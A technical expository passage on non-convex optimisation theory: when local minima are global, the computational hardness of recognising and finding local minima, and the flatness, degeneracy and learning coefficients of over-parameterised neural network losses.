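Furman and colleagues assume that the target is realisable, meaning that some choice of parameters reproduces it exactly, and that the loss is the squared error averaged over all possible inputs. They call a set of parameters minimum-norm if no other parameters with the same outputs have a smaller sum of squares. They prove, with a proof checked in Lean, that every minimum-norm local minimum is global. They call this landscape benign, but in a weaker sense than usual, since it allows degenerate saddles and excludes spurious minima only at minimum-norm points.

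The proof uses the fact that, at a minimum-norm critical point that is not a global minimum, some connected group of N nodes has spare capacity, meaning directions that carry no signal. Changing all N nodes together by an amount t along these directions changes the output by t^N times a fixed pattern, chosen to reduce the error. Changing only some of the nodes has no effect on the output, so the loss falls only in proportion to t^N.

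The result fails without the minimum-norm condition. Furman and colleagues give an example of a network with three inputs that has learned two of the three terms in its target and is stuck at a spurious local minimum. Its parameters have a squared norm of 14, although 8 would be enough to produce the same outputs. Learning the third term takes three small changes at once, which together reduce the loss in proportion to their product. Because of the superfluous parameters, each change also causes an error elsewhere that increases the loss in proportion to the square of the change. When the changes are small, the squares outweigh the product, so the loss rises overall.

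The condition is less restrictive than it sounds. Gradient flow preserves it when started from a minimum-norm point, and a ridge penalty drives the flow towards it exponentially fast from other starting points. Other assumptions matter too, since spurious minima can appear if the target is not realisable or the network contains a cycle.

Some realisable targets are still hard to learn. The parity of a set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A tree tensor network can compute the parity of any subset of its inputs, but a theorem of Kearns implies that gradient descent on the average loss cannot learn every such parity in a number of steps polynomial in the number of inputs.

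Furman and colleagues suggest that degenerate saddles cause the difficulty. For the parity of all n bits, with n a power of two, they examine the point where every entry of every node is ½ and the network gives odd and even the same score on every input. This point is a saddle. Moving a small distance ρ away from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times ρ^(n/2+1), because all n/2 bottom nodes and the top node must change together. With 32 inputs the exponent is 17, and numerical checks for n = 4 and n = 8 suggest that the true exponent is even larger. However, the bound only describes the loss near this one point. It does not show that training runs pass close to it, or that such saddles explain the hardness in Kearns's theorem.

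## The cost of finding and recognising a local minimum

The third demand on a solution concept was tractability, which covers both recognising a local minimum and finding one. Both can be hard for general non-convex objectives. Even on a landscape that Furman and colleagues call benign, gradient descent cannot learn every parity quickly, so the shape of a landscape alone does not determine how hard it is to search.

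Complexity theory measures how a method's running time grows with the length of its input. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a fixed power of that length. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every question in NP. It is strongly NP-hard if it remains NP-hard when all the numbers in the input are small. The usual assumption, P ≠ NP, is that no NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

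### Polynomials of low degree

Ahmadi and Zhang classified both tasks for polynomials in many variables. "Easy" in this table means solvable in polynomial time.

| Question | Degree 1 or 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a critical point? | easy | easy | easy |
| Is this a second-order point? | easy | easy | easy |
| Is this a local minimum, or a strict one? | easy | easy | strongly NP-hard |
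| Is there a critical point? | easy | strongly NP-hard | strongly NP-hard |
| Is there a second-order point? | easy | semidefinite programs | strongly NP-hard |
| Is there a local minimum, or a strict one? | easy | semidefinite programs | strongly NP-hard |

A semidefinite program is a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and standard software solves moderate-sized ones well.

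Cubics are the surprising case, because their second-order points are easier to find than their critical points. Critical points of a cubic can encode any system of quadratic equations. If q₁, …, q_m are quadratic functions of x, the derivative of

y₁q₁(x) + … + y_m q_m(x)

with respect to yᵢ is qᵢ(x). A critical point therefore solves all the equations, and any solution x gives a critical point with y = 0. Equations such as xᵢ² = 1 force variables to be 1 or −1, which is enough to express NP-hard puzzles.

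The Hessian of a cubic polynomial changes linearly with position, so the points where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue form a convex set. The cubic is convex on that set, and every second-order point minimises it over the set. A search for a local minimum can therefore use convex methods and skip the critical points outside the set.

Ahmadi and Zhang prove that a point of a cubic polynomial with zero gradient and a positive semidefinite Hessian is a local minimum exactly when it meets one further condition: the gradient of the cubic terms is zero along every direction of zero curvature. The function y² − x²y fails this test at the origin, because its zero-curvature direction is (1, 0), where the gradient of −x²y is (0, −1). The origin is a local minimum along every straight line through it, but on the parabola y = x²/2 the function equals −x⁴/4, which is negative for every x ≠ 0.

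A strict local minimum of a cubic must be non-degenerate, because a step t along a direction of zero curvature would change the function only by a multiple of t³, which cannot be positive for both signs of t. Local minima of cubics are tractable, but none is global, because a polynomial of degree exactly three decreases without bound in some direction.

### From a graph to a polynomial of degree four

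The proof of hardness at degree four uses copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix D is copositive if xᵀDx ≥ 0 for every x with no negative coordinates. Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that deciding whether a matrix fails to be copositive is NP-complete. They then reduced this problem to one about local minima.

Multiplying x by t multiplies xᵀDx by t². If the expression is negative anywhere in the region x ≥ 0, it is therefore negative arbitrarily close to the origin. So the origin is a local minimum over that region exactly when D is copositive. Substituting xᵢ = uᵢ² removes the constraint and gives a polynomial of degree four,

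h(u) = Σ dᵢⱼuᵢ²uⱼ²,

which has a local minimum at the origin under the same condition. Its gradient and Hessian at the origin are both zero, so slope and curvature give no help.

Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, use matrices that encode stable sets. A stable set in a graph is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and deciding whether a graph has one with r vertices is strongly NP-hard. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for each pair of vertices that share an edge and 0 elsewhere, let J be the matrix of all ones, and let k = r − ½. The matrix is

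D = k(A + I) − J.

If the graph has a stable set of s vertices, setting xᵢ = 1 on it and 0 elsewhere gives xᵀDx = ks − s², which is negative when s > k. A theorem of Motzkin and Straus gives the converse, so D is copositive exactly when the graph has no stable set of r vertices.

Take three vertices in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. The largest stable set is {1, 3}. To ask about r = 2 we use k = 1.5, and the polynomial is

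h(u) = 1.5(u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + u₃⁴ + 2u₁²u₂² + 2u₂²u₃²) − (u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)².

At u = (t, 0, t) this equals −t⁴, so the origin is not a local minimum. For r = 3 we replace 1.5 by 2.5. The polynomial is then at least ‖u‖⁴/4 everywhere, so the origin is a strict minimum.

The same polynomials show that it is hard to decide whether a local minimum exists. If the graph has a stable set of r vertices, h has no local minimum. Suppose h had a second-order point other than the origin, and consider only the vertices where that point has non-zero coordinates. The second-order condition implies that the matrix for these vertices has no negative eigenvalue, so their largest stable set has at most k vertices. But h is zero at every critical point, which is possible only if that stable set has at least k vertices. It would then have exactly k vertices, which is impossible because k is not a whole number. The origin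 is therefore the only candidate, and it is not a local minimum because h takes lower values arbitrarily close to it.

Deciding whether h has a local minimum thus answers the question about stable sets. If h has a local minimum, that minimum is strict, so deciding whether h has a strict one is equally hard.

### When a minimum certainly exists

The same argument without the squares applies to the quadratic xᵀDx over the unbounded region x ≥ 0, where deciding whether a local minimum exists is also strongly NP-hard. A continuous function always has a minimum over a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces, so the question there is how to find a local one. Pardalos and Vavasis listed this question in 1992 among seven open problems in numerical optimisation.

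Ahmadi and Zhang add the constraint x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ R for a very large R. If the graph has no stable set of r vertices, the origin is the only local minimum. Otherwise, every local minimum lies on the distant face where the sum equals R. Finding any one local minimum therefore determines whether the graph has such a stable set, which is an NP-hard problem. An approximate location is enough, because R can be exponentially large. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always return a point within distance cⁿ of a local minimum, for any constant c.

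Special structure can make a local minimum easier to find. Ahmadi and Zhang cite concave knapsack problems, for which a 1990 method by Moré and Vavasis finds a local minimum in polynomial time, although finding a global one is NP-hard.

Local minima are harder to recognise when a function has kinks. For a smooth function, an easy first test is to check whether the gradient is zero, but for a piecewise-linear function the corresponding test is equivalent to testing for local minimality itself. In *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, Ye (2026) examines whether testing is fast when the number of variables, d, is small. If the function is written as a maximum of minima of linear functions and its description has length s, listing the possible cases takes time of order s raised to a multiple of d. Ye shows that, in general, the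 exponent must grow in proportion to d, and extends the hardness result to the losses of small convolutional ReLU networks.

These lower bounds depend on an assumption about how long it takes to find k mutually connected vertices in a graph. Similar results often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving certain logical formulas takes exponential time. Ye reports that OpenAI refuted that hypothesis in 2026, but the refutation affects neither Ye's assumption nor P ≠ NP.

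### Approximate second-order points

Murty and Kabadi complained that textbooks and software manuals gave readers the impression that algorithms reach local minima in non-convex problems. Theorists now usually prove that an algorithm reaches a point that passes Hazan's test, meaning that the gradient has length at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is below −√ε. Checking these conditions takes polynomial time for polynomial objectives of any degree. If the objective is bounded below and smooth enough, such points always exist, and a simple counting argument shows how long it takes to find one.

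Suppose the starting value is Δ above a lower bound on f, no Hessian eigenvalue exceeds L in size, and the Hessian changes by at most B per unit of distance. While the gradient is longer than ε, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ε²/(2L). If the gradient is short but some eigenvalue is below −δ, we can move a distance t = 2δ/B along its eigenvector, in whichever direction does not increase f to first order. The change in f is then at most

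−δt²/2 + Bt³/6 = −2δ³/(3B²).

With δ = √ε, L = B = Δ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, every gradient step lowers f by at least 5 × 10⁻⁹ and every curvature step by at least 6.7 × 10⁻⁷. The method therefore stops after at most 200 million steps. Making ε 10 times smaller makes this limit 100 times larger.

Better use of the Hessian reduces the number of steps needed. Cubic regularisation, which minimises a second-order Taylor polynomial plus a cubic penalty at each step, takes on the order of ε^(−3/2) steps to make the gradient shorter than ε. *Finding Stationary Points under Higher-Order Smoothness* (Zhou, Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026) surveys such rates. It also cites a lower bound by Carmon and colleagues, which shows that if we assume only that the gradient changes at a bounded rate, no method can improve on the order of ε⁻² steps in sufficiently high dimensions, even if it makes random choices and uses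 derivatives of every order.

The running time buys a point that passes the test, which need not be near a minimum. All of these pass with ε = 0.01:

| Function | Point | Smallest Hessian eigenvalue | Why it is not a local minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04x² | 0 | −0.08 | strict maximum |
| y² − x²y | (0, 0) | 0 | lower values on y = x²/2 |
| h(u) above, with k = 1.5 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | lower values along (t, 0, t) |

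Reducing ε below 0.0064 excludes the first point. The other two pass at every tolerance, because at both points the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue.

The strict-saddle property rules out such cases. If a function is (θ, γ, ζ)-strict saddle, ε < θ and √ε < γ, then every point that passes the test is within ζ of a local minimum.

The step count also depends on its assumptions about f. A general cubic polynomial is not bounded below, and its curvature has no upper limit. Ahmadi and Hall (2026), in *On Approximate Computation of Critical Points*, show how much this matters. They construct cubics with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 whose critical points must satisfy

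x₁ = 1 and xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² + 1.

The coordinates begin 1, 2, 5, 26, 677, and each has about twice as many digits as the one before. With 40 variables, the chain has 20 terms, and the last has about 93,000 digits. Even for a point whose gradient is shorter than √n/4, the number of digits needed grows exponentially with n.

Simple critical points can also be hard to approximate. At the origin, the length of the gradient of a cubic in n variables is at most √n times the cubic's largest coefficient. Ahmadi and Hall prove that, for any fixed power of n smaller than √n, it is NP-hard to find a point where the bound holds with that power in place of √n, even for cubics that have an exact critical point with all coordinates in {−1, 0, 1}.

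A small gradient can also be poor evidence that a critical point is near. Suppose Q(x) is a sum of squares that is zero exactly when x solves a system of quadratic equations. The derivative of eʷQ(x) with respect to w is the function itself, so every critical point solves the equations and is a global minimum. Ahmadi and Hall show that a polynomial-time method for finding critical points of such functions would also compute Nash equilibria. But decreasing w makes the gradient as small as we like without bringing x any closer to a solution.

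### PLS and CLS

NP-hardness is a poor measure of difficulty when a solution always exists and is easy to check. For search by repeated improvement, theorists instead use the class PLS (polynomial local search). A PLS problem has a finite but possibly very large set of candidates, a score for each, and a fast rule that proposes a neighbour of any candidate. The task is to find a candidate whose proposed neighbour has no better score.

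One example is the problem of dividing the vertices of a weighted graph into two groups so that moving any single vertex would not increase the total weight of the edges between the groups. A solution always exists because there are finitely many divisions, so a sequence of improvements must end. However, n vertices can be divided in about 2ⁿ ways, and the sequence can be exponentially long. A problem is PLS-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in PLS, and PLS-complete if it also belongs to PLS. Researchers widely believe that no PLS-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time.

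CLS, or continuous local search, is the counterpart of PLS in which the candidates fill a bounded region and both the score and the update rule are continuous. Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues prove in *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) that CLS contains exactly the problems that reduce to running gradient descent on a bounded region. They also prove that CLS consists of the problems in both PLS and PPAD, which includes computing Nash equilibria and approximate fixed points of continuous maps.

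The difficulty of finding approximate critical and second-order points of a smooth function in two variables depends on the region:

| Target | Whole plane, function bounded below | Unit square |
|---|---|---|
| approximate critical point | PLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| approximate second-order point | PLS-complete | PLS-complete |

*The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization* (Hollender and Zampetakis, 2023) settled the upper left entry. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) settled the lower right entry. On a square, avoiding strict saddles therefore makes the task harder unless PLS = CLS, while in one variable both targets are easy to find.

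Kontogiannis and colleagues start from a problem about the whole numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ. A function C maps each number to another in this range or to itself, and C(1) is greater than 1. The task is to find a number that C maps to a smaller number, or one that C maps to a larger number that C leaves unchanged. For example, if C maps 1 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 to a smaller number, then 5 is a solution.

Kontogiannis and colleagues turn the puzzle into a landscape of sloping channels on a square grid. Each number that C moves has a vertical channel, and a horizontal channel leads from its end to the channel for the next number. Descent follows these channels until it reaches a dead end, which is a solution. Channels have to cross, and the crossings create additional critical points, but they shape the surface to curve clearly downwards in some direction at each of these points, so only the dead ends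 contain approximate second-order points. Computing the height at any one place requires only a few applications of C, even though the landscape has exponentially many cells.

The difficulty does not come from the boundary of the square. The result holds even if every approximate critical point, including the boundary kind, is at least 1/12 from the edge, and the slope, the curvature and the Hessian's rate of change are all at most 1.

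### Why a continuous descent rule stops at the barrier

The untilted double well f(x) = (x² − 1)² shows how the two targets differ. Suppose an update rule moves x to x + d(x), where d is continuous and never points uphill. The slope is positive just left of the barrier at 0 and negative just right of it, so any move must go left from the left side and right from the right side. Since d is continuous, d(0) must be zero. The rule therefore stops at 0, which is a local maximum with second derivative −4.

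A rule that leaves the maximum must move to one side, which makes it discontinuous there. The rule that moves x to (x + 1)/2 avoids this discontinuity and converges to the minimum at 1 from every starting point. But it goes uphill from height 0 at x = −1 to height 1 at x = 0, and it requires knowing a minimum in advance.

With two variables, another problem is that there may be no continuous way to choose the direction of escape. For x³/6 − xy²/2, the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 at every point of the unit circle. If we follow the eigenvector for −1 continuously once around the circle, it makes half a turn and returns pointing the opposite way, so no continuous choice of this direction exists on the whole circle.

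Kontogiannis and colleagues generalise this obstruction. Suppose a continuous update rule on the square is fast to compute and every point it barely moves is an approximate second-order point. Finding a point that a continuous map barely moves is a problem in PPAD, so finding an approximate second-order point, which is PLS-hard, would also be in PPAD. This would imply PLS = CLS.

The result covers deterministic rules with continuous updates. It therefore excludes perturbed gradient descent, which escapes saddles by moving randomly, and the curvature steps in the count above, whose direction can change abruptly. Ordinary gradient descent is continuous and stops at saddles, although from a random start it almost never converges to a strict saddle.

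### Exponentially small tolerances

Finding approximate second-order points is PLS-hard, even though methods exist that find them in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε. These results are consistent because polynomial time is defined relative to the length of the input, so the number of steps must be polynomial in log(1/ε), not 1/ε. For example, writing down ε = 10⁻³⁰ takes about thirty digits, but a method that needs 1/ε² steps would take 10⁶⁰ steps.

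The hard landscapes use such tolerances. Their grid has about N = 6 × 2ⁿ cells along each side, and after rescaling to the unit square, ε is proportional to 1/N⁴. With n = 20, N is about 6.3 million and 1/N⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻²⁸, and constant factors make ε smaller still. Adding one to n divides ε by about 16 and multiplies a bound of order 1/ε² by about 256. The theorem therefore gives little information about a search that stops at ε = 0.001.

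Hardness results also exist for objectives closer to practice, such as those in contrastive learning, where a model learns from triplets to place each item nearer to a similar item than to a dissimilar one. *The Complexity of Finding Local Optima in Contrastive Learning* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding a local maximum of the total weight of correctly ordered triplets is PLS-hard, even when all items lie on a line. For the triplet loss, a common continuous objective, finding a critical point is CLS-hard. The paper also shows, without any unproved assumption, that local search takes exponentially many steps on some datasets.

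Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units can classify a given set of examples correctly. The theorem shows that good weights can exist without being easy to find, but it does not make every training problem hard. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that the datasets that make the problem hard may be nothing like those that people train on.

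Some of the hardness results go beyond isolated worst cases. Ahmadi and Hall note that, unless P = NP, any efficient method must fail on a "significant portion" of cubic polynomials, in a precise technical sense. They also show that a method for approximating critical points of cubics known to have one could be used to find a large group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph, which researchers believe is infeasible when the group is below a certain size. The random inputs in that argument are graphs rewritten as polynomials, and neither result shows how often a loss computed from real data is hard to minimise.

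## Why over-parameterised networks rarely have strict minima

The hardness results assume little about where an objective comes from. The loss of a large neural network has a particular structure that usually leaves no strict minimum for training to find, for two separate reasons. First, we can often change the network's weights without changing the function it computes. Second, a network with more parameters than values to fit can usually fit them in infinitely many ways.

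### Rescaling and swapping units

A ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v contributes v·ReLU(w·x) to the output. For any α > 0, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), so replacing w by αw and v by v/α leaves the contribution unchanged for every input. As α varies, these weights trace a curve along which the loss is constant. If w and v are both zero, this rescaling doesn't change the weights, but we can change w alone without changing the loss because v is zero.

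An unpenalised ReLU network therefore has no strict local minimum if training adjusts the weights on both sides of at least one hidden unit. This holds for good and poor minima alike, however few parameters the network has. The strict minima in the earlier student–teacher problems are consistent with this because Huang and colleagues fixed the output weights at 1, which made rescaling impossible, and Zimmermann and colleagues described each unit by its size and direction, which rescaling does not change.

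Swapping two hidden units, together with all their weights, also preserves the function. If the units have different weights, the swap moves the parameters by a fixed, nonzero distance, so a strict minimum stays strict and has a copy elsewhere. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) shows that a student with exactly as many units as its teacher, n, has n! isolated global minima, all permutations of one another. For 17 units, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ minima.

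When a network has more units than the teacher, its global minima form continuous sets, because two units with weights αu and (1 − α)u compute the same function as one unit with weights u. Extra units also create flat directions in the loss for other activation functions. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes the exact solutions when a network has more units than it needs. Units that share the incoming weights of a needed unit must have outgoing weights that sum to the required total, and the contributions of any other units must cancel out. In either case, we can usually shift some outgoing weight from one unit to another without changing the loss.

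### Counting parameters and equations

Suppose that a network has d parameters and one output, and that we train it on n examples with squared error. An exact fit must satisfy n equations in d unknowns. Each equation normally removes one dimension, so if d is larger than n we expect the exact fits to form a surface of dimension d − n. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proves this under three conditions:

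- The network's outputs depend smoothly on its parameters. This excludes ReLU but not a version with its corner rounded off.
- No two examples have the same input.
- We may change the labels by an arbitrarily small amount.

The last condition ensures that each equation removes one dimension, because for almost every choice of labels, the gradients of the n outputs are linearly independent at every exact fit. With 50,000 parameters and 1,000 examples, the surface has 49,000 dimensions. If each example has ten outputs, there are 10,000 equations and the surface has 40,000 dimensions.

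At every point of the surface, the Hessian has n positive eigenvalues and d − n zero eigenvalues. An exact fit is therefore never a strict minimum, even if the network has no symmetries.

The count does not show that an exact fit exists, so the surface may be empty. For a class of smooth ReLU-like activation functions, Cooper proves that an exact fit exists when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. According to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), exact fits probably appear well below that width.

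Counting equations against parameters does not apply to spurious minima, where the error is not zero, or to models that cannot fit their data. Liu, Zhu and Belkin point out in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020) that very large models often train on so much data that the number of equations is comparable to the number of parameters. Such a model may have no exact fit.

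### A hyperbola of exact fits

The smallest example has one linear unit with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, and one training example with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

f(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

Both causes are present, since we can rescale the weights and there are two parameters but only one equation. The exact fits form the hyperbola ab = 1. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1. On the hyperbola, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 along the curve and a² + b² across it. The only other critical point is the origin, a strict saddle with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

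| Weights (a, b) | Output for input x | Sharpness a² + b² | Highest loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 2 | 0.011 |
| (2, 0.5) | x | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| (10, 0.1) | x | 100.01 | 0.50 |

The loss is not convex near any of these minima. The determinant of the Hessian is (1 − ab)(3ab − 1), which is negative when ab exceeds 1, so the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at points arbitrarily close to every exact fit. Liu and colleagues show that this is typical of over-parameterised models. The minimisers of a convex function form a convex set, but the exact fits of these models typically form a curved surface, which is not convex. Results on strongly convex functions therefore do not apply to such a model, even in a small neighbourhood of a solution.

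### Flatness and generalisation

A long-standing hypothesis holds that networks generalise better, meaning they make better predictions on new data, when training ends in a flat minimum. One argument is that small errors in the weights barely change the loss at a flat minimum, so we can describe the solution with fewer digits. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses rescaling to show that common measures of flatness alone cannot support this hypothesis.

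The three networks in the table make the same prediction for every input, so they generalise equally well, but their sharpness differs by a factor of 50. Dinh and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, we can rescale any minimum with a non-zero Hessian into an equivalent one with sharpness as large as we like. Another common measure of sharpness, the highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum, also changes under rescaling.

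A third measure is the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays within ε of its minimum value. On the hyperbola, this region is a strip whose width shrinks like 1/a as a grows. The integral of 1/a diverges, so the strip has infinite area. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is also infinite for ReLU networks with non-zero weights in both layers, so every such minimum is infinitely flat by this measure.

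These results do not rule out a correlation between flatness and generalisation among the minima that training reaches, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have found one. Training may seldom reach the sharp copies of a good solution that rescaling produces. Still, curvature alone cannot explain a correlation that depends on the choice among weight settings that compute the same function.

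Flatness can be measured in a way that rescaling does not affect. On the hyperbola, for example, we could measure curvature using relative changes in a weight instead of absolute ones. This gives a²·∂²f/∂a² = a²b², which is 1 at every exact fit. *Positively Scale-Invariant Flatness of ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) constructs an invariant measure for ReLU networks and reports that minima that are flat by this measure generalise better, including in some cases where ordinary flatness shows no such relationship.

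### What a penalty restores

Adding the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), with λ between 0 and 1, makes points on the hyperbola unequal. Setting the gradient to zero gives two equations, and their difference and sum are

(b − a)(ab − 1 − λ) = 0 and (a + b)(ab − 1 + λ) = 0.

The solutions are the origin, which is still a strict saddle, and the two points a = b = ±√(1 − λ). At these two points the Hessian has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries 1 − 2λ, so its eigenvalues are 2 − 2λ along (1, 1) and 2λ along (1, −1). Both points are strict global minima. Flipping the signs of both weights maps one point to the other and changes neither the output nor the penalty.

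With λ = 0.01, the minima are at a = b = ±0.995 and have curvatures 1.98 and 0.02. The model outputs 0.99 instead of 1, which is the same kind of bias that the ridge penalty caused in the convex problem with two identical features. Reducing λ reduces both this bias and the curvature that makes the minima strict. If λ is 1 or more, the origin is the only minimum, and the model outputs zero.

A penalty on the size of the weights does not remove a symmetry that preserves their size. If we add a second linear unit, the output becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. For a given output, the penalty is smallest when a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂, and the best output is still 1 − λ. The minima therefore form the circle a₁² + a₂² = 1 − λ, much like the sets of rotated factors in matrix factorisation. So even a penalised network may have no strict minimum if it has more units than it needs.

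### Distance to the set of minima

When the minima form a set, the natural question is how quickly the loss rises with distance from the set. Let S be the set of local minima with value f*, let r(w) be the distance from w to S, and let μ be a positive constant. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, compare four conditions near a point of S:

- Quadratic growth: f(w) − f* ≥ (μ/2)r(w)².
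- Error bound: ‖∇f(w)‖ ≥ μr(w).
- Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality: ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f*).
- Morse–Bott property: S is a smooth surface, and at each of its points the Hessian has curvature at least μ in every direction perpendicular to S.

They prove that if f has continuous second derivatives, each condition implies the others, although μ may become slightly smaller and the neighbourhood may shrink. If S is a single point, all four reduce to non-degeneracy. Without continuous second derivatives, the conditions may not be equivalent. For example, x²y²/(x² + y²), set to 0 at the origin, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality there, but its minima form two crossing lines.

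The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality gives the rate of convergence directly. Write E = f(w) − f* for the remaining error. Under gradient flow,

dE/dt = −‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ −2μE,

so E falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt). For gradient descent with a small enough step size η, the earlier proof for strongly convex functions carries over, because it never uses the uniqueness of the minimum. Each step again removes at least a fraction ημ of the remaining error. Łojasiewicz's bound on path length also applies, with exponent ½, and limits the length of a gradient flow path to √(2E₀/μ), where E₀ is the initial error. A path that starts close to S therefore ends at a single point nearby instead of drifting along the set.

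In the hyperbola example, ‖∇f‖² = (a² + b²)(ab − 1)² = 2(a² + b²)f, so the inequality holds wherever a² + b² is at least μ and can fail only near the origin. For example, a² + b² is at least 1 wherever ab is at least ½, so we can take μ = 1 there.

Liu and colleagues extend this calculation to any model with squared error. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the n outputs, and let e be the vector of errors. Then ∇f = Jᵀe, and

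‖∇f‖² = eᵀ(JJᵀ)e ≥ 2μf,

where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ, the tangent kernel. If the model has fewer parameters than examples, JJᵀ always has a zero eigenvalue, so this argument gives nothing. With more parameters, the points where it has one normally form a set of only n − 1 dimensions. In the hyperbola example n is 1, and that set is the origin.

In a network of large width m with random starting weights and a linear output layer, the tangent kernel changes only by order 1/√m within a ball of fixed radius around the start. If the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive at the start, the inequality holds throughout the ball once the network is wide enough. Gradient descent then converges geometrically to an exact fit inside the ball. For models that cannot quite fit their data, Liu and colleagues suggest requiring the inequality only while the loss is above some threshold.

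Convergence near a set of minima also depends on the method. The function ½(x² + 1)y² satisfies all four conditions along the line y = 0, so gradient descent converges quickly near it. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the Hessian, can fail badly there. Rebjock and Boumal give a family of starting points that shows this. One of them is 0.01 from the line, and a single Newton step from it lands about 67 from the line.

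If the loss rises more slowly than r², where r is the distance to the nearest minimum, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality fails. For example, (x² + y² − 1)⁴ grows like r⁴ near the unit circle. Ko and Li (2022), in *A Local Convergence Theory for the Stochastic Gradient Descent Method*, handle such cases with a weaker condition, that a step against the gradient has a component towards the nearest minimum. They assume that the set of minima is bounded and that the step sizes shrink on a suitable schedule. Stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a random sample of the data, then has only a small probability of leaving a neighbourhood of the set if it starts close to the set and the noise is low. Runs that stay in the neighbourhood converge almost surely to a global minimum.

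### Measuring degeneracy by volume

All four conditions fail at a point where surfaces of minima cross. If we change the target in the hyperbola example from 1 to 0, the loss becomes ½a²b², and its minima are the two axes. At the origin, where the axes cross, the Hessian is zero.

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such points by measuring volume instead of curvature. For an analytic loss, the region near a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value has a volume proportional to

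ε^ℓ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

as ε approaches zero. The exponent ℓ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A smaller ℓ means that more of the nearby parameters are almost as good as the minimum.

| Loss near the chosen minimum | Minima nearby | ℓ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² at (0, 0) | one strict minimum | 1 | 1 |
| a⁴ + b² at (0, 0) | one strict minimum | ¾ | 1 |
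| a⁴ + b⁴ at (0, 0) | one strict minimum | ½ | 1 |
| ½(ab − 1)² at (1, 1) | a curve | ½ | 1 |
| ½a²b² at (0, 0) | two crossing lines | ½ | 2 |

A non-degenerate minimum with d parameters always has coefficient ℓ = d/2. The third and fourth rows show that a very flat strict minimum can have the same ℓ as a whole curve of minima, so ℓ alone doesn't determine whether a minimum is strict.

Unlike sharpness, the learning coefficient does not change under analytic changes of coordinates, a known result restated in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026). It is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), so Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument does not affect it.

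The coefficient matters most directly in Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates it as data arrive. After n examples, parameters whose average loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n have lost almost all their probability. The probability that remains near a solution is therefore roughly proportional to the volume at ε = 1/n, which scales roughly as n^(−ℓ). If two solutions have equal loss and coefficients of 10 and 12, then after 10,000 examples the first is about 10⁸ times as probable, apart from constants and logarithms. *Patterning* (2026) describes this as a preference for simpler solutions. However, *Math for AI safety* (2026) cautions that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent.

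For a trained network we have to estimate ℓ by sampling. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the usual estimator. Starting from the trained weights w*, a sampler takes gradient steps with added noise, and a penalty on distance keeps it near w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

where β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. At a non-degenerate minimum, with many examples and a weak penalty, this gives about d/2, as it should. The penalty measures distance in the original weights, so in practice the estimate may lose some of the exact coefficient's invariance.

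*From Global to Local* (2025) compares samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, for which the true coefficients are known. Samplers that adapt the step size for each parameter were the most accurate and were less sensitive to the overall step size.

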